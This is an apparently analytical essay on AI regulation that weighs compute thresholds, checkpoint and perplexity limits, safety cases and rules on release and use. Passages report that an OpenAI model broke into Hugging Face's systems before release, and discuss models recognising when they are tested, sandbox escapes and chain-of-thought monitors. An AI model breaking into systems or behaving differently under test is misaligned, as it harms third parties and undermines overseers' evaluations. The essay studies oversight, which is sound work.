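Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, says in a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's policy staff that regulators could keep up with better pre-training algorithms by revising the compute threshold. It argues that a change in how companies build models is the larger problem. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute. More of the improvement in models now comes from methods whose compute regulators either give too little weight or don't count.

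One is reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, it rose from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and Epoch AI thinks that the same amount of further pre-training would have made almost no difference. (Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, so training doesn't deserve all the credit.)

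The EU counts post-training compute, which Heim and Koessler advised against, so the total for a model like o1 would rise slightly. If the base model is above the threshold, the increase doesn't matter, because the company already has to evaluate the model throughout its life. But a base model below the threshold can become much more capable without crossing it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began with the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI reports that reinforcement learning with a fifth as much compute as pre-training raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. This brought the total to about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, little more than a third of the EU threshold.

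This mismatch may shrink. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, a pace that can't last long once reasoning training uses about as much compute as pre-training. At that point, reasoning training would make up a large share of any accurate total. But a simple sum would still weight every operation equally, even if reasoning training added more capability per operation.

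Compute spent when people use a model is harder to account for with a training threshold. A model can do better by thinking for longer or by using tools such as a web browser. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, whose tools make Anthropic's models much more capable programming assistants with no further training. Evaluators can address this for models above the threshold by testing them with the tools and thinking time that a determined user would give them. But the same tools may turn a model below the threshold into a dangerous system that nobody has a duty to test.

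Adding up all the computation used to run a model wouldn't solve this, because the total mainly measures the model's popularity. Pistillo and colleagues note that for a popular model, this total can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. Researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre have proposed counting users directly as an indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. That might help to find models whose wide use makes their failures damaging, but it would do little to find a dangerous model with few users.

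Distillation exposes a gap in the rules for counting training compute. In one early case that Epoch AI describes, the small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. The Commission's guidelines let a provider leave out the teacher's training compute. A company could therefore train a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, distil it into a student with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and report only the smaller figure for the student. The guidelines also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, although Epoch AI says the quality of that scoring directly determines what the model learns.

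Counting the teacher's compute would close the gap in principle, but it would also cover many small, weak models trained partly on a large model's outputs. It is more practical to rely on the teacher's own training run, which usually has to be large. If the teacher's developer plans to sell it in the EU, the Commission should learn of the run and can ask what the company intends to distil from the model. This works less well when an outsider trains a student on the outputs of someone else's model, because the teacher's developer may not know that the student exists.

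Distributing a training run doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a company that split a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP between ten data centres would still have to notify the Commission. But the total would be harder to verify. A firm that rents out chips can confirm what happened on its own machines, but no operator of just one of the ten data centres would see a total above the threshold. Companies that sell their models openly, and have a lot to lose from a false report, will probably still declare their runs. A developer that wants to hide a run has a much better chance of doing so than it would with a single cluster.

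Epoch AI expects the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on training compute, and it doesn't conclude that regulators should drop the measure. Compute can still help them decide which developers to examine, even if it becomes less and less informative about what a particular model can do. In line with Epoch AI's suggestion of regulating organisations as well as models, a single large training run could trigger duties for everything the developer builds. A company that distilled a small model from a large one would then have to test both. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would still not be covered unless its developer had crossed the threshold with another model.

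## The case for capability limits that hold back training

Some supporters of capability limits think the limits can apply before a dangerous model exists. They agree that testing a finished model comes too late to prevent it, but argue that a rule can use earlier evidence, such as tests of a partly trained model, the previous model's results, or a number the training software reports during the run. In November 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both backed versions of this view, though they disagree about who should have the power to stop a training run.

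### Testing checkpoints and stopping the run

Under a checkpoint rule, the developer and the enforcer first choose an ability to watch, a test for it, and a score at which the run must stop. The developer then saves a checkpoint at agreed intervals for testers to evaluate. A checkpoint from pre-training can only continue a text, so testers first give it some quick post-training to make it follow instructions. Training continues unless a checkpoint reaches the stopping score, in which case the developer halts the run and resumes only with the safeguards the rule requires for that ability.

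The stopping score has to be well below the dangerous one, because by the time a checkpoint fails the test, its weights already exist. In an invented example, a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks could seriously help an attacker. Suppose models gain at most 8 percentage points between tests, and skilled users later get up to 10 points more out of a model than the testers did. The run should then stop at 42%. More frequent tests would reduce the 8-point allowance, and better elicitation by the testers would reduce the 10-point one. A developer can make up for poor estimates of these allowances with a wider margin if it accepts that some harmless runs will stop early.

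Checkpoint rules fit reinforcement learning better than pre-training, because a model in reinforcement learning already follows instructions. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has advised developers to use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train. It also suggested that developers track whether a model recognises when it is being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for this. Recognising a test isn't dangerous in itself, but it makes every other test less trustworthy, so it is sensible to limit it early.

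### Making the next run depend on the last model

A rule can also restrict the training of a new model based on tests of the previous one. The developer tests its current model thoroughly, and the results determine the model's capability level. Each level requires safeguards, such as a set standard of security for the model's weights and a set degree of monitoring during training. The developer may not start the next training run until the safeguards for the current model's level are in place. A more cautious rule would require the safeguards for the level above.

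The rule presumes that a successor will be at least as capable as the current model, so nobody has to predict exactly what the next model will do. The developer could rebut that presumption, for instance by showing that the next model is a small weather-forecasting model.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* limits both deployment and development. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model under development reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

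In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to see how the model behaved. Evidence about capability helped delay a run that hadn't started, though the case isn't a clean test of a capability limit because OpenAI was also responding to a security failure. OpenAI was free to change its own rule, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that it was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models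 approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

The method works badly if capabilities jump suddenly from one model to the next. A company whose current model gives no help with biological weapons might meet every condition and then train one that does. Small trial runs with the new methods reduce this danger by giving a preview of what the full model could do. Newcomers are harder to assess because they have no previous model to test. A regulator could judge them by other companies' models of similar size, but would then be using something close to a compute threshold again.

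### Limiting a number that training already produces

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a long text of N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity = e^L

An average loss of 1.0 gives a perplexity of 2.72, and a loss of 0.9 gives 2.46. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers often report the loss itself and call it log-perplexity.

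This number is available throughout pre-training because pre-training adjusts the weights to lower the same kind of loss, which the software calculates on the training text as it goes. For a fairer measurement, the developer runs the current checkpoint on held-out text, which the model has never trained on. This requires no tools or clever prompts, so the result doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried. Scaling laws also predict loss more directly than they predict any particular ability. A limit of 0.75 could therefore apply both to a planned run that the developer expects to finish below 0.75 and to a run that falls below it unexpectedly.

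When Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed limits of this kind on 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he published figures for the company's own models. The perplexities below follow from his log-perplexities:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
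| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he can't predict |

The scores are measured on a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI's graph, which also shows the models in between, is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz reads it as showing new improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards and a huge leap by GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

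Pachocki's limits would be "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers could cross the first limit after reaching a milestone, and his example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They would then set another limit and another milestone.

When OpenAI gave its model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 a series of open mathematics problems, it solved one after another. Pachocki is particularly worried that AI could make a similar run of discoveries about pre-training as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on monitoring would keep pace. A compute cap would do little about this, because the gains would come from ideas instead of more chips, but a perplexity limit would register them. An employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the same point in a personal post that Mowshowitz quotes, calling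 perplexity "directionally much better than just compute".

### What a perplexity limit would measure

Perplexity lies somewhere between an input and a capability. A developer with a more efficient training method could stay under a compute limit but would reach a perplexity limit sooner, because perplexity is a result of training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed studying language models' abilities by pre-training loss instead of model size or compute, partly because smaller models can also do well on tasks that people had thought only large ones could manage.

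But no one fears a model's ability to predict the next token of OpenAI's code. Pachocki admits that perplexity does not directly correspond to a task people care about, and that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. So whoever sets the first limit, like someone setting a compute cap, must pick a number without knowing which abilities will appear just beyond it.

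The scores are also hard to compare between companies, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 1,000 nats on a 4,000-byte text, but one company's software splits the text into 1,000 tokens and the other's software splits it into 1,250. The average loss per token is 1.0 for the first model and 0.8 for the second, although they predict the text equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, which would give both models 0.25 nats, or about 0.36 bits, per byte.

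Microsoft was able to compare its base model directly with OpenAI's because the two companies use the same tokens and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test text. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, which Suleyman put in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He called this access a special case and said the industry would need other test sets. A shared test set would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on it could get a very good score without a better model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that, for now, outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they depend on the company's internal code. An inspector with access to both the code and the checkpoints could recalculate them.

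These difficulties matter less if each company's limit is set relative to its own earlier models. Mowshowitz argues that people at first most need the trend within one family of models. For example, a regulator could forbid a company to improve on its last model's score by more than a set amount until it had met new monitoring requirements. This would slow each company without requiring anyone to decide whose model was best.

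A much bigger gap is that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. A company that reached the limit could keep its base model and put its money into reinforcement learning. The limit might then speed up one part of training while holding back another. To cover this gap, the limit would have to rely on what Pachocki calls "other measurements", which would probably be ordinary capability evaluations, with their usual problems.

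He also warns that text has some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. If, for illustration, the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, from 0.99 to 0.91, would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable loss. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would also remove a fifth, though the step is only a quarter as large. Limits at equal intervals would therefore allow bigger and bigger leaps in ability, so a safe series of limits would have to get closer together as loss approached its unknown minimum.

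According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. An average can hide serious errors on particular passages. This is a good reason not to rank models by perplexity alone, but it is a weaker objection to using perplexity to limit development, which only requires the score to give some warning that new abilities may be close.

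### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's rules for reinforcement learning cover part of what perplexity misses. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star".

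The documentation has to cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors what it does. 卜 describes the next steps in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Another staff member looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety, and the head or a vice-president of research.

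The rules still apply after approval. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run at once. The leader in charge of a run is directly accountable for its safety case, and the company counts this in performance reviews.

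A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, so nobody has to measure a danger before stopping a training run. Because the danger is still uncertain, though, people can dispute how much proof is enough. OpenAI says that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Reviewers who demanded aviation-grade evidence would probably stop most frontier runs, while those who accepted any well-organised document would stop almost none.

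The guidelines also leave out pre-training, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) described a wider process with three stages: research, in which the company trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes, then internal deployment, then external deployment. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. These reviews mostly restrict where a model may go after training, so they limit use more than training. The conditions in the research stage restrain training itself. OpenAI says that it requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that frontier models should train with no live internet access. It relies more on sandboxes and monitoring at this stage because it is less certain that the model will behave as intended.

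Outside assessors now do some of the checking. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They receive access to training checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems as their work requires. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks they are good choices but have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Such reports could expose a weak safety case, but OpenAI's own leaders hold the veto over a training run.

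### Amodei's proposed law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) calls for legislation instead of relying on companies' own rules. Amodei considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first, but he thinks developers now need to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposes five principles, which he describes as an early outline. One is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help to improve its successor. The others more directly affect whether a training run can start or continue.

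Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes the proposed rules in full. Developers at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or government-licensed third parties would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators with nearly the access of an employee would check how the company's safeguards work in practice. If a model reached a given capability level without meeting the safety and security standards for that level, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

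Amodei's November proposal goes further than Anthropic's earlier ones because it also covers training. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* summarises the framework that the company proposed in June 2026. It would have applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could have blocked or withdrawn dangerous models, which Amodei compared to inspecting aircraft before they ship. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would likewise have let a judge suspend only a model's release or use.

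The June framework used compute to choose which developers to regulate, with a plan to move towards capability-based criteria as dangerous models came to need less compute. Amodei's law could keep using compute for that purpose and still stop training runs because of a model's capabilities.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the required risk assessments but asks who would judge whether they were good enough. He worries that a company could satisfy the law with a report that gave regulators little information. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers, while keeping its separate safety policy. He has similar doubts about testing, which the leading companies already do. Giving an authority the power to block training would partly address this complaint, if it could act on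 its own judgement rather than the developer's.

### Who could stop a run

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. They also want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They favour measuring capability by perplexity together with other evaluations, and think the conditions for passing the first threshold should concern whether people can still monitor the models.

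Their unusual reason for a permanent kind of limit is that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so better alignment alone wouldn't justify removing every limit. But perplexity doesn't measure how a model compares with people, so somebody would have to translate such a limit into a score. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

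The proposals and practices differ most over who makes the decision:

| Proposal or practice | Who decides whether training continues | Who verifies | What remains unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki's perplexity limits | Developers, by common agreement | Nobody named | The first limit, the milestone and the start date |
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI's senior leaders, each with a veto | Other staff, a board committee, auditors and outside assessors | How strong the evidence must be |
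| Altman and Brockman's thresholds | Developers under shared standards, with "society" to settle how far AI may exceed people | Nobody named | The limits, their enforcement and the role of governments |
| Amodei's law | Public authorities | Agencies, licensed third parties and evaluators inside the company | The capability levels and what evidence would show that a model had reached one |

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes the central difference as one between an agreement among laboratories and a law. It also reports that Amodei welcomed the perplexity figures as a step towards a common measure of capability. So the two companies may be able to agree on what to measure even if they disagree on who should enforce a limit.

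OpenAI has at times been more specific about government's role. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority that could inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute, and raised the possibility of limiting how fast frontier capability grows each year. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company has more recently called for international standards and said that state laws, a federal framework and CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, could help regulate development. These would be natural places for a perplexity limit, but Altman and Brockman don't assign it to any of them.

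Under a voluntary agreement, developers could revise a technical limit in weeks, and they already have the data. But each would know that a rival might quietly continue training. Altman and Brockman complain of making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Publishing scores helps only if someone can check them. A law could compel companies to give inspectors access to checkpoints and test text, and could bind companies that never agreed to a limit.

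The law would need to define "a model that reaches a capability level" more precisely, because the phrase could refer to the last finished model, a checkpoint, or a planned model whose capabilities are only forecast. An authority allowed to act on forecasts could refuse a run in advance, but it would have to defend those forecasts in court against a company with better data. If the law required a test result, the authority could only halt a run partway through or, if the legislature allowed it, hold back the next one.

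## The case for regulating release and use

The fourth camp would regulate release and use, where its members think most harm happens. Koonin (2026), a senior fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that governments already regulate AI applications at home but would find it hard to verify limits on development worldwide. But some members of the camp dislike controls on release almost as much as controls on training.

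### What SB 1047 required before training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the clearest American attempt to impose legal duties that apply before training. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, as well as expensive fine-tuned versions of them.

| When | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training began | Guard the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut down training and every copy under its control; adopt and publish a safety protocol with a testing procedure and conditions for a shutdown |
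| Before release, or any use beyond training and testing | Assess whether the model could cause "critical harm"; keep the test results; take reasonable care to add safeguards |
| Afterwards | Hire an independent auditor every year; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

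The bill did not require official approval for a training run. Its only outright prohibition was on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and that prohibition exempted use for training and testing but covered a company's other internal uses. The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model. The attorney general could seek an injunction, which might have stopped a developer that started training without the required protections.

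Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticised the bill for selecting models by cost and compute. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

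Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 never objects to duties that begin before training, though people often cite the veto in support of regulating deployment. He wrote that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe and called for safety protocols and "proactive guardrails". Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, finds this hard to reconcile with rejecting a bill whose main demand was a safety protocol. Still, a law that depended on the setting in which people use a system would normally start to apply at deployment, whether or not Newsom intended that.

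### Harm depends on who uses a model, and for what

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a fuller argument from context in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Their main example is phishing. A phishing email is an ordinary email that asks someone to open a link or an attachment. The malicious part is the web page or the file, which the model has no access to. A developer could therefore reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

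Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. A model guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong at the places where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

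This is awkward for a capability limit, because almost any useful model *can* help someone do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead measure marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools. In 2024 they reported that the marginal risk from open models was low for finding software flaws automatically, but substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. Their finding on software flaws may be out of date, given OpenAI's later worries about Astra.

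The argument from context shows that limiting a general ability has significant drawbacks, but not that such a limit would fail. A model without information about growing viruses can't help anyone grow one, whatever the setting. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions, such as training models to refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, and say that their essay is mainly about misuse.

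An AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own initiative doesn't need a malicious user. Context still matters, but the relevant context is the developer's own network and the permissions the developer gave the agent. So if a model can do harm before release, the argument from context still applies, but it supports regulating conditions inside the company.

Misuse is harder to detect when a model's weights are public. Narayanan and Kapoor think a company hosting a closed model can often identify abuse by reviewing an account's past queries. The developer can't do this once the weights are published, so preventing harm depends more on defences outside the model.

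### Whether training injures anyone

A training run normally takes place in a data centre and hurts nobody. James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, relies on this idea in a column for The Blaze (2026), a conservative news site. The column responds to Amodei's September call to slow down. He argues that companies should answer for "concrete failures", and that a committee's fear of what someone might eventually create can't justify indefinite restrictions on everyone else.

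Czerniawski points to GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI withheld the full version in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, because of worries about fake news, impersonation and spam. The model now looks primitive, and the feared disaster never happened. The example is a reasonable warning about alarmist forecasts, but it is an odd argument for moving limits from training to release, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-2 and held back only its release.

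Kapoor and Narayanan make a more careful case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A limit on training to prevent misuse would do at least the first two. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger reasons for precaution, especially if a less restrictive policy could address the danger, but they don't rule it out.

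The argument that training injures no one depends more heavily on the facts than the other arguments for regulating release and use. It fails if models can do serious harm during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before their release. Czerniawski replies that developers can fix such failures with better-isolated test environments, tighter access and closer monitoring. That is a fair answer to calls for a general slowdown. But these are requirements for how a company trains and tests its models, so they regulate development too, though they don't limit how capable the resulting model may be.

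If training is harmless but nobody can recall a model after publication, a regulator could still act in time by checking the model before publication, but not by waiting for a concrete failure. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee quotes a warning that waiting for stronger evidence could make mitigation impossible if capabilities leap suddenly, but also that early measures could prove ineffective or unnecessary.

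The principle also has a gap: the law forbids plenty of conduct that usually injures no one, such as drunk driving, because the risk is high enough. Defenders of unrestricted training therefore have to argue that its risk is small or too uncertain, and can't rely on the absence of injury.

### Power over research and the market

Kapoor and Narayanan worry about what a government would need to do to keep most people from having powerful AI. They expect it to need licences and restrictions on open weights, and they ask whether it would also restrict researchers' movement. American governments have tried similar controls before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Federal officials also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer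 who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed the export restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The fear of control over research isn't far-fetched, since the MIRI treaty would openly ban some research. But a limit on release can also give officials broad discretion. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal AI legislation, says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Kapoor and Narayanan are also wary of approvals for each release. The more useful protection against arbitrary power, at either stage, is probably a law that states its criteria and lets a court review each decision. Limits on training do go further in one respect, because they also prevent research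 on the models they prohibit.

Some smaller developers object to an industry-wide freeze on commercial grounds. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models said that under a freeze, whoever has the strongest model today would dominate the market. The United Arab Emirates backs his institute, and he estimates that its model is about six months behind the leaders. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint about a "privately coordinated slowdown". Both have an obvious interest in the outcome, as do the leading companies asking for a slowdown.

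How much this objection matters depends on the kind of limit. A freeze would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind. A fixed ceiling on capability would stop the leaders first, and his institute could keep training until it caught up. A limit on how much each company could improve on its own last model, as in some versions of a perplexity limit, would let the leaders keep their lead.

Czerniawski adds that large firms can absorb the costs of compliance more easily than new competitors. SB 1047 dealt with much of this problem by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train. Rules on use can be worse for small firms and for customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have regulated AI in decisions about jobs, loans and other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's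 algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

Private agreements between the leading companies also have a legal problem. According to NPR, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging an illegal deal to slow development. A statute would make such a deal largely unnecessary. Other opponents of a slowdown say that Chinese companies would use it to overtake American ones. Susan Rice, formerly President Obama's national security adviser, would address this by negotiating with China to freeze both training and release. If only the United States limited release, American companies would at least still have the models they had built.

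The objections about state power and market power concern the drawbacks of controlling training. They apply whether or not models cause harm before release, and whether or not anyone can recall them. The drawbacks would remain even if the danger were great enough to justify controlling training.

### Defences outside the model

Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the ability of a society to withstand harm and adapt to it. When internet worms began to do billions of dollars of damage, software makers improved browsers and operating systems, patched flaws more effectively, and paid people who reported them. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years. They have helped defenders a lot, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

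Kapoor and Narayanan propose defending against biological weapons by screening orders of synthetic biological material and tracking access to dangerous supplies. These measures help regardless of which AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. They think trying to confine powerful AI to a few companies would delay its spread only briefly, because open models are at most a few months behind the best closed ones. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could eliminate even that delay.

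This argument is stronger if nobody can recall a published model, since outside defences may then be the only ones left. It also applies to harm before release, because a well-defended hospital is harder for either a criminal or a company's runaway agent to break into. But it is mostly an argument for building defences, and a government can do that while also limiting training. A few months' delay could be quite valuable if hospitals and power companies used it to fix their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before deployment could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

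Defenders also need capable models. If a limit prevents a model from being built, nobody can use that model to find and repair flaws. A limit on release could let hospitals and software makers use the model before the public does. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's general picture of AI but shares this concern. It argues that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack.

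Resilience also depends on work that governments often do badly. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the federal government isn't known for the long-term funding and coordination that defending them would take. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they say that regulators are right to emphasise use over development, apart from exceptions such as transparency rules. But they concede that some measures they favour, including open release of models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

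They accept that trade because they consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. People who think the risk is real have good reason to refuse the trade, because society might not survive such a disaster and so could not adapt to it.

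### Regulating the developer as an organisation

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate large developers as companies avoids much of the need to choose between regulating training and regulating release. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. Because planned spending counts, the duties could begin before a company's first large training run. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could count spending on compute alone.

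They have a good reason for not using a dangerous capability as the trigger. A company that comes under regulation only when it finds such a capability has an incentive not to look. Under a spending test, the company is covered whatever its tests find. (It might still avoid looking if a bad result would stop its work.)

Ball and Ramakrishnan don't commit themselves to particular duties, and describe a range:

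- The lightest regime would require regular disclosure about training, safety tests and important internal uses, and about any dangerous abilities the company discovers.
- A stronger one could also require a written plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and independent auditors for especially risky decisions.
- The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and continuous inspection.

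A licence could let the government stop a training run, whereas with disclosure alone it would only know that the run was happening. ARI complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026) that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A regime based only on disclosure would not fix that problem.

Even so, regulating the company can cover dangers that a threshold for individual models misses. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method instead of a model, or an employee might sabotage the systems that keep models contained. A developer might use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a company with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each might pose little danger alone, but the agent could consult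 the weaker model.

The approach also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as new, because a company could report at fixed intervals and again whenever it made a decision likely to increase capabilities substantially.

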